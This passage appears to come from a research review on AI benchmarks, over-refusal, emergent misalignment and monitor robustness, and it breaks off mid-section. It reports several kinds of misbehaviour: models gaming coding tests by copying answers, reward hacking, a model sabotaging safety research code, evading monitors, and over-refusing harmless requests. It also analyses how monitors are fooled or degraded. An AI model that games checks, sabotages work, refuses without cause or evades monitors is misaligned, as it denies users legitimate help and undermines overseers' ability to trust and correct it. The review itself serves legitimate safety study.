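Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter any prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Because the prompts keep changing, it should be harder to memorise than a fixed test, but some prompts do repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

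In the paper's main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. The rest was Cohere's own data for instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and programming. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, which the Arena data did not target.

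| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets this as a highly specific gain that does not generalise. The MMLU scores support the narrower claim that the gain did not carry over to a test of factual knowledge. They are weak evidence that training on Arena data harms other abilities. The version with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points, less than the version with 30% Arena data, and with one model per mixture, the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Arena data also replaced other data, so any loss may come from removing that data.

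The experiment also doesn't show why the ArenaHard score rose. The model may have become more helpful with requests like those on the leaderboard, learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly, or been trained on prompts similar to those in the test. Human ratings on new requests from people who don't use the Arena would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why image benchmarks held up

Older machine learning benchmarks remained surprisingly good at ranking models after years of tuning. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected and labeled new pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set, but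 the ranking of the models hardly changed.

On CIFAR-10, the newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new pictures, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning to the old pictures had inflated their scores. The best one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an approach from before modern neural networks became standard fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a new ImageNet test from only the easiest candidate pictures, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

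*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. The two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point, even among the top submissions, so repeated use of a test barely inflated scores in these competitions. The exceptions usually had unrepresentative splits or very small test sets, in one case with only 90 public examples.

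Training can give a language model more information about a test than an image classifier gets from being tuned on its test score. Each time a developer checks the classifier's score, they learn very little. A percentage reported to one decimal place can take 1,001 values, so it is about as informative as the correct label of a single ImageNet picture, chosen from 1,000 classes. Limiting the number of checks further limits what the developer can learn. A language model trained on web pages, however, may have the test's questions and answers in its training data. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) draws a similar contrast between image benchmarks and models trained on the whole internet, though it notes that language models' scores on old and fresh tests still correlate.

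Image classifiers had also had about equal practice, because most of them learned from the training pictures that came with the benchmark, in the same format as the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. By giving their models equal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly restored the conditions under which image rankings proved so stable.

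### What two high coding scores contained

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and their fixes. A model receives the report and the code, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. After the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark, examined why models were still failing. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

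They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%). Many tests required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function, and others checked for features that the description didn't include. If no model could pass those 82 problems by following the instructions, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

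To score higher, a model would have to guess the hidden details or remember them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django software project had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This shows they had seen parts of the test, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

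OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

The pass rate and the audit imply that the top model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks to be broken, leaving 531 sound ones, while its human reviewers judged 249 to be broken, leaving 482. So at least 56 of the model's passes were on broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second.

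Some of these tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The first review found this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the second in about 69. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 26 of its passes by the first review's count, and 36 by the second's, came on tasks with other faults, mostly unstated requirements, overly strict tests or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed what the tests required or already known it, and the audit did not investigate which.

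Some models also passed SWE-bench Pro in a simpler way, by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes to the code). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. These models found the answers during the test, so removing the problems from their training data would not have prevented the copying. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping a test set private prevents only one cause of inflated scores.

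### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it enters game-like environments without instructions and has to discover the goal by trying things. In early 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both tests, released ARC-AGI-3 that March. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model at launch was 0.50%, although people can solve every environment.

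Different models achieved these two scores, so the drop does not measure how well any one model's ability transferred. It is still large enough to cast doubt on whether 84.6% reflected a general ability to work out new rules. Developers may have tuned their models specifically to grid puzzles. Alternatively, ARC-AGI-3 may require skills that grid puzzles never tested, such as exploring an environment and remembering the effects of earlier actions. In that case, the ARC-AGI-2 score could be a good measure of a narrower skill.

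Scores on the new test then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9%, about 37 points higher, with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

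The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows that a near-zero score on a new format need not reflect a lasting limit on what models can do. The score could have risen because models became better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, or because developers trained them on similar games once they knew the format. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would need to test the same models on another unfamiliar format before developers had much chance to train for it.

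## Safety training and the safety tests it was not aimed at

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse some harmless ones too, which researchers call *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B to refuse toxic prompts. Both models then withstood more than 90% of attacks, but they also rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic.

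Each training step changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so teaching it to refuse one prompt also affects its responses to others, especially those it processes similarly. The model processes toxic prompts similarly, so once it has learned to refuse some of them, it will refuse new ones. It may also refuse a question about killing a Linux process for the same reason. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

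Developers can add harmless examples to the training data to teach the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) varied how closely these examples resembled the harmful ones. With less similar examples, fewer attacks succeeded but the model refused more harmless requests. The paper attributes this to the model having learned a broader rule for refusing, based partly on wording that harmful and harmless requests share.

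*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened refusal without any training, by adding a vector to the model's activations. As the strength increased, the model refused both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further, so stronger refusal was not always more selective.

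How often a model over-refuses also depends on what else its training rewards. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained a search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers, with rewards for both safety and helpfulness. The agent refused fewer than 15% of 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often. Tests that contain only harmful requests would miss this difference. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a model that refuses indiscriminately would pass every safety metric in the paper.

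### The cost to reasoning

Safety training can also lower scores on tests of ability, a loss that researchers call the *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by measuring one model twice. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and the model has paid a tax if Δ is negative.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how safety training affected reasoning accuracy in s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length. Training it on SafeChain, a set of safety examples with written reasoning, reduced its average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%. Training it on DirectRefusal, a set of plain refusals, reduced accuracy by 30.91% but made the model safer than SafeChain did. DirectRefusal reduced the accuracy of two other reasoning models by 15.16% and 14.64%.

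These comparisons show that the additional training caused the loss, but not that its safety content did. A model that reasons at length might lose accuracy after training on any large set of short answers. Training a copy on equally short answers to harmless questions would be a useful control.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in defining the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety fine-tuning. SafeChain reduced accuracy by less than a quarter as much as DirectRefusal did. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss further, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment, described below, found no loss of ability.

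### What comparisons across models can show

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same trade-off by comparing finished models. It put 121 models through 46 tests, in more than 5,000 runs, and combined the results into nine scores. One score measures resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another measures how readily a model answers harmless requests. Models that resisted more jailbreaks tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the two scores was −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20).

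The correlation of −0.39 is modest, since differences in jailbreak resistance account for only about 15% of the variation in the other score (0.39² ≈ 0.15). For plainly harmful requests, the correlation with answering harmless ones was −0.22, and the interval nearly reached zero. Both intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 100 independent models, so the estimates are less precise than 5,000 runs would suggest.

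The privacy score, which covers behaviour such as reproducing email addresses from training data, was nearly independent of the other scores. Its average absolute correlation with them was 0.13, and six of the eight correlations were not statistically significant. Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard safety training doesn't address privacy. However, privacy correlated at 0.38 with the score for handling harmful requests, which is almost as strong as the correlation behind the trade-off they emphasise.

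*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar trade-off in models' decisions. The models played managers choosing between two options. In 1,428 scenarios, the option that achieved the business goal also harmed people. In 1,012 control scenarios, the option that did so damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Achieved the goal when only objects were at risk |
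|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

The models that Simhi and colleagues tested in 2025 fall almost on a line from reckless to overcautious. When asked directly, they rated the harmfulness of the options much as people did, so the reckless ones had not simply failed to notice the harm. Simhi and colleagues warn against training on the test scenarios, because a model could then score well without being safe in other situations.

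Neither study shows that training a model to be safer makes it less useful, because their correlations compare models from companies with different customers, policies and data. Suppose one developer's model resists 90% of jailbreaks and answers 70% of harmless requests, and further training raises these figures to 95% and 80%. A more permissive developer's model goes from 50% and 92% to 60% and 95%. Across these four versions, the models that resist more jailbreaks tend to answer fewer harmless requests, yet training improved both models on both measures. Conversely, if more capable models do better on both tests, the correlation across models could be positive even though each round of safety training makes a model less helpful.

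Some pairs of models in the aiXamine results improved on both measures. Claude-4.5 scored 98.5 for jailbreak resistance, up from 70.5 for Claude-3.5, and 82.3 for answering harmless requests, up from 67.2. Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so this comparison can't identify a cause either, but it does show that a developer can improve on both measures at once.

Comparing models built on the same base comes closer to a causal test. *Distillation* trains one model on another's outputs. Deniz and colleagues report that distilling reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 into one base model reduced its score from 56.9 to 2.6 on handling small, misleading changes to a text. A second distillation method, applied to the same kinds of base model, did much less damage to this ability and improved it in one case.

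### Training on bad behaviour

Fine-tuning experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers control what changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The training data did not mention politics, human welfare or the model's own aims. The fine-tuned model still gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model gave almost none. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*.

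Two controls help explain the result. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the model giving people harmful code without telling them.

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar effect in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. On scales from 0 to 1, its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.35. The training had not targeted the model's goals or preferences, but its score on a set of questions about them fell by 0.46.

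MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied one way this could happen during ordinary development. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at around the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

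The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools to take a series of actions. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem. Safety training that covered a wider range of situations worked better.

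### Training on good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, fairness and planning for what might go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update to machines in use. An answer scored higher if it offered a safer workaround, specified when to abort any update, and stated the remaining risk.

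The experiment compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The first received only standard reinforcement learning data. The second received the same data, but with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the second model scored 0.607 and the first scored 0.406.

The more important results come from 53 evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, that researchers had built independently of the trait data. They covered subjects including deception, reward hacking and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the three evaluations with significant losses, so a developer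 considering this training can't tell from the paper what it might make worse.

In another version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. The score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A version trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

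The trait-trained model showed no sign of a safety tax. Its accuracy was 4.7 points higher than the baseline's on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Monitors that read its reasoning also detected misconduct at least as well as before. Because the baseline received other training, comparing the two models doesn't rule out a decline from the starting point. But on these tests, the trait data was at least as good a use of computing power as the data it replaced.

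The reported error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between training runs, and a second run with the same data might give somewhat different results. The 53 evaluations also overlap in what they measure, so the 44 gains are not all independent.

#### How much of the gain was refusal?

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, both on the alignment evaluations (23.9% compared with 13.2%) and in everyday conversations (2.7% compared with 1.5%). Refusing may be the right response to some of the test prompts, but refusing more often is a much simpler change than becoming more honest.

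To check this explanation, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores only on prompts that neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of those 20 evaluations measured the traits used in training. Their average gain was 0.20, while that of the other 13 was 0.06. The gains also varied widely among the 13:

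| Evaluation | Baseline refusal rate | Trait-trained refusal rate | Gain on prompts neither model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Deception in images-and-text tasks | 8.3% | 15.9% | +0.011 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

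On the last three, the improvement almost disappears once refusals are removed. This comparison may understate the gains, because the trait-trained model may have refused the prompts on which the baseline behaved worst. Even so, these three results do not show that the model became more honest when it did answer. More of the medical and coding gains remains after refusals are removed.

The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The smaller gain on real data could mean that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, or that those evaluations had less room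 for improvement.

### Shared traits or similar graders?

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many alignment tests partly measure the same underlying traits. A model that becomes more honest in medical conversations would also be more honest about its code. As evidence, they compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was weak, at 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. When they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

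They also calculated the *first principal component*, the single combination of scores that captures the most variation among the models. It accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. This component could reflect general ability, since a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false claims. When the researchers controlled for ability, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component still accounted for 28.8% of the variance.

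Some pairs of tests on the same subject, such as two tests of flattery, were strongly correlated, but two reward hacking tests were not. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that two tests measure the same thing based on their names.

These correlations alone would not have predicted gains on 44 of 53 evaluations. With an average correlation of about 0.1, a developer who selected the OpenAI model that did best on one of these tests could expect only a small gain on another. The trait training instead changed the model directly, and may have changed a trait that varies little among models already on the market.

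The gains could instead come from graders rewarding similar features. The training criteria rewarded visible caution, admissions of uncertainty and careful plans. If graders in the other evaluations also reward these, the model could score higher across all of them without being any more trustworthy. In the two-score model, the errors would then be positively correlated, and the held-out channel would exaggerate the gain.

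As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same 5% of conversations while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from the reward, not from reading the conversations alone. But the reward could have taught the model either better behaviour or the features that graders like, and this control cannot distinguish between the two.

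The impossible coding tasks are more informative. OpenAI has described them as problems with no honest solution, so a model that passes the unit tests must have cheated. Careful phrasing does not change whether a program passes, so graders' tastes can't easily explain the health-only model's large gain on these tasks. The multi-domain model's gain did not come from refusing, since it refused these tasks less often than the baseline. However, when Jagadeesh and colleagues measured misconduct on impossible coding tasks as part of their monitoring tests, the rates for the two models were almost the same, at 49.7% and 47.3%.

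A third possibility is that the trait training made the model more competent in general. The model also improved in science and programming, which have no obvious connection to honesty or fairness, and greater competence would help with medical questions too. Competence explains the coding result less easily, because a model that is better at programming can also be better at cheating.

On this evidence, shared traits are a reasonable explanation for part of the spread, particularly from health conversations to coding. The explanation is weaker for deception, where much of the measured gain came with more refusals. A better test would compare the models using evidence that doesn't depend on a grader's taste, such as logs showing whether a model did the work it claimed.

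### Why some good training did not spread

Training on descriptions of good behaviour has had much weaker effects. Tice and colleagues (2026) reported that training on documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI made them behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether such effects would last in a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between general pre-training and later refinement.

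One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which AI systems chose the aligned action. These documents included invented news articles, stories and textbook chapters. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose the misaligned action. A third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

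On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly further from the training documents. On seven chat evaluations, the models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as the baseline, and on one of them the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. On agentic tests, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

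OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made questions of alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learned good behaviour more readily in later training. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't include a copy trained on an equal quantity of documents about something else. It does show that a single comparison could mislead, since a team that compared only the model trained on good examples with the baseline would have seen improvements in chat and credited them to the good examples.

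The midtraining and trait experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one spread further:

- *What the model learned from.* The midtraining documents described what other AI systems had done. In the trait experiment, the model wrote its own answers and received rewards for them.
- *When the training took place.* Extensive reasoning training followed the midtraining and may have overwritten its effects. The trait conversations were part of the reinforcement learning itself.
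- *What counted as good.* The documents presented a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The trait conversations involved competing values, and a blanket refusal was not enough for a good score.

Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other domains, so a wide range of subjects does not seem to have been necessary. This result complicates the lesson from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose chat-style safety training failed to repair agentic behaviour. Their model had already learned to cheat in coding environments, so the safety training had to undo a habit in a setting it did not cover. The health-only model had no such deliberately trained habit. Safety training may influence behaviour more easily in settings it does not cover if reinforcement learning has not already rewarded something else there.

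No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the midtraining scenarios at the same stage of training. One copy would face the scenarios as tasks and be rewarded for its own choices, while the other would train on them as documents. If only the rewarded copy improved on agentic tests, the difference would come from the training method rather than the subject matter.

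## Training against one monitor while measuring others

*Monitorability Is Trainable* notes in its review of earlier work that penalising signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning can remove those signs without stopping the misconduct. A developer who trains against one monitor therefore needs a held-out channel to check the result. In a July 2026 report, Aether tested how well such checks work by training Qwen3-8B against one channel at a time and measuring the effects on five others.

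### Six channels and a control

The task was the coding exercise described earlier, which a model can pass by hard-coding the expected answer. In runs where the model stayed honest throughout, its score levelled off at about 60%, so hard-coding could raise it further. Many runs applied the suspicion penalty at its full weight of 1. Because the experimenters needed some hacking to study, they also tried a weight of 0.5 and a weight that rose from 0 to 1 during the run.

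Four of the six channels were language models that rated suspicion from 0 to 10. The weak monitor, Claude Haiku 3, had an AUROC of about 0.90 on a set of example hacks, and the strong monitor, a DeepSeek chat model, had one of about 0.99. Each monitor had one version that saw only the model's output and one that also saw its reasoning. The other two channels were probes, one for deception and one for reward hacking on these programming problems.

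The experimenters fed the trained model's text to a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probes on the copy's activations, so a probe could get worse only if the text changed. A probe on the trained model's own activations could also fail because training had altered how the model represents deception. Aether's results may therefore understate the risk to probes that developers run on the trained model itself.

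A set of control runs had no penalty. A model that hacks more often also writes differently, and that difference alone can affect a monitor.

### Evasion and degradation as numbers

To track evasion, Aether used the average suspicion score that each channel gave to hacks. To track degradation, it used *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of bad and good cases, counted in standard deviations:

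d' = (average score of hacks − average score of honest code) / standard deviation

If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, d' converts directly into an AUROC. Draw one hack and one honest program at random. The difference between their scores averages d' standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations, so the chance that the hack scores higher is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

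where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A d' of 0 gives 0.5, which is guessing. The weak monitor's AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d' of about 1.8, and the strong monitor's 0.99 to about 3.3.

This invented example shows how the two failures differ. A monitor's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a developer set its threshold at 0.6 before tuning.

| | Average score, hacks | Average score, honest code | d' | Hacks flagged | Honest code flagged |
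|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.70 | 0.50 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evasion only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 50% | Almost none |
| Degradation only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 | 16% | 2% |

Moving the threshold to 0.5 restores the original rates if only evasion has occurred, but no threshold can restore them once d' has dropped to 1. A developer who flags at most 2% of honest code will then catch only 16% of hacks, whether or not the hacks' average score has changed.

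If a monitor becomes less accurate without the model evading it, reviewers can easily notice because they receive many false alarms. Evasion is harder to notice because it reduces the number of alerts, as a real improvement in the model's behaviour would.

### What happened to the held-out channels

The strong monitor was very hard to evade. When trained against it, the model started hacking only if the penalty was very low. Aether averaged only the runs in which the model's hacking rate exceeded 10% at some point.

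Most monitors became slightly worse even in the control runs. After subtracting that loss, Aether found the following pattern:

| Channel penalised in training | Tendency in the other channels' d' |
|---|---|
| Strong language-model monitor | Most improved |
| Weak language-model monitor | The probes got worse |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors got worse, with wide error bars |

The first result is encouraging, but it depends on the few conditions in which the model still hacked. It could also occur without any improvement in the monitors. If the penalty removed subtle hacks and left blatant ones, the remaining hacks would be easier for every channel to tell from honest code.

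Training against a probe may have harmed the language-model monitors more than it harmed the other probe. A developer who trains on probes and keeps language-model monitors for the final check therefore can't assume that the two will fail independently because they use such different methods. In some cases the penalised channel degraded less than channels held out of training. Aether's researchers could not explain why, and said they could not have predicted the direction of the spillover between probes and monitors.

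A model that learned to evade one version of the weak monitor usually evaded the other version too, but evasion carried over much less to the probes. In one estimate, when the weak output monitor's average score for hacks fell from 0.90 to 0.80, a probe's score fell only from 0.80 to 0.789.

When the strong monitor's score for hacks fell, the weak monitor's score fell at least as much. But the strong monitor's scores fell only slightly, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so this is little evidence of how the weak monitor would score a model that had thoroughly fooled the strong one.

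Evasion was more closely linked across the channels than degradation was, though Aether was unsure how seriously to take the difference. If the difference holds elsewhere, a held-out monitor that a model has learned to evade may still separate good cases from bad ones once the developer sets a new threshold.

#### One run in detail

In the run with the boastful model, the experimenters penalised the model using the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The strong monitor with the same access gave honest code increasingly high suspicion scores, and its d' fell from 3.75 to 1.25. This corresponds to the drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810 reported earlier.

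The drop to an AUROC of 0.810 is a severe loss in practice. If the monitor's scores for honest code and hacks follow bell curves with equal spread, and its threshold flags 1% of honest code, it would catch 92% of hacks at a d' of 3.75 and 14% at 1.25.

The weak monitors and both probes lost nearly all ability to tell hacks from honest code, so a new threshold would not have fixed any of them. The weak monitors began rating hacks as harmless, while the probes began scoring everything as suspicious.

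These results come from one model, one short coding task and a few dozen runs, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. They are good evidence that training against one channel can damage another that the developer kept out of training. Another model or task might reverse any single entry in the table, so the results are poor evidence about which pairs of channels are safe.

### Losses without any penalty

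*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses than the slight ones in Aether's control runs. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that each contained a shortcut: programming, hard mathematics problems, and translating theorems into the formal language Lean. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning became much less accurate even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a reward for low suspicion reduced the monitor's accuracy further on all three tasks.

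A developer who penalises a model when one monitor flags it, and then sees another monitor get worse, can't assume that the penalty was responsible. Without a control run that omits the penalty, the decline might equally come from the task reward.

Task training does not always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make reasoning easier to monitor early in training. The gains were uneven, and training in one domain did not reliably improve monitorability in that domain or any other. One likely reason for the different results is that Anwar and colleagues built shortcuts into their tasks, so the reasoning could look like an honest attempt even when the output was not.

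### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to use fewer reasoning tokens. This training targets only length, but it may remove text that a monitor needs to detect misconduct.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model wrote eight responses to each science question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. If all eight were correct, responses longer than their median length lost part of that reward. After 200 training steps, median reasoning length on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 of these questions, had dropped from 881 tokens to 261.

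A judge model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on two criteria. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and legibility is whether an unaided person can follow it. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, √(coverage × legibility), so a poor rating on either lowers it. The average score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.794 to 3.480. It also fell on two tests not used for the shortening, from 3.869 to 3.628 on AIME competition mathematics and from 3.958 to 3.872 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

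Shortening also reduced the model's ability. Accuracy dropped from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME. The shortening had not targeted AIME's subject, but it affected AIME accuracy much more than the monitorability score.

It is hard to say how much a drop of 0.314 on this scale matters, because the score rates the reasoning and does not count misconduct caught. Reasoning can look more complete to a judge while giving a monitor less help. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, rewarding low suspicion raised a judge's coverage rating from 0.81 to 1.67 on programming and from 2.13 to 3.27 on mathematics, but the monitor's accuracy fell on both tasks.

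#### When detection survives

A more direct test comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They shortened the reasoning of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods:

- a hard limit on length during training
- a target length stated in each prompt
- a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem

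They then added something to a question that might sway the model, and checked whether a monitor that saw only the reasoning could tell when the addition had changed the answer. Their measure combines the monitor's true positive and true negative rates, and higher scores are better.

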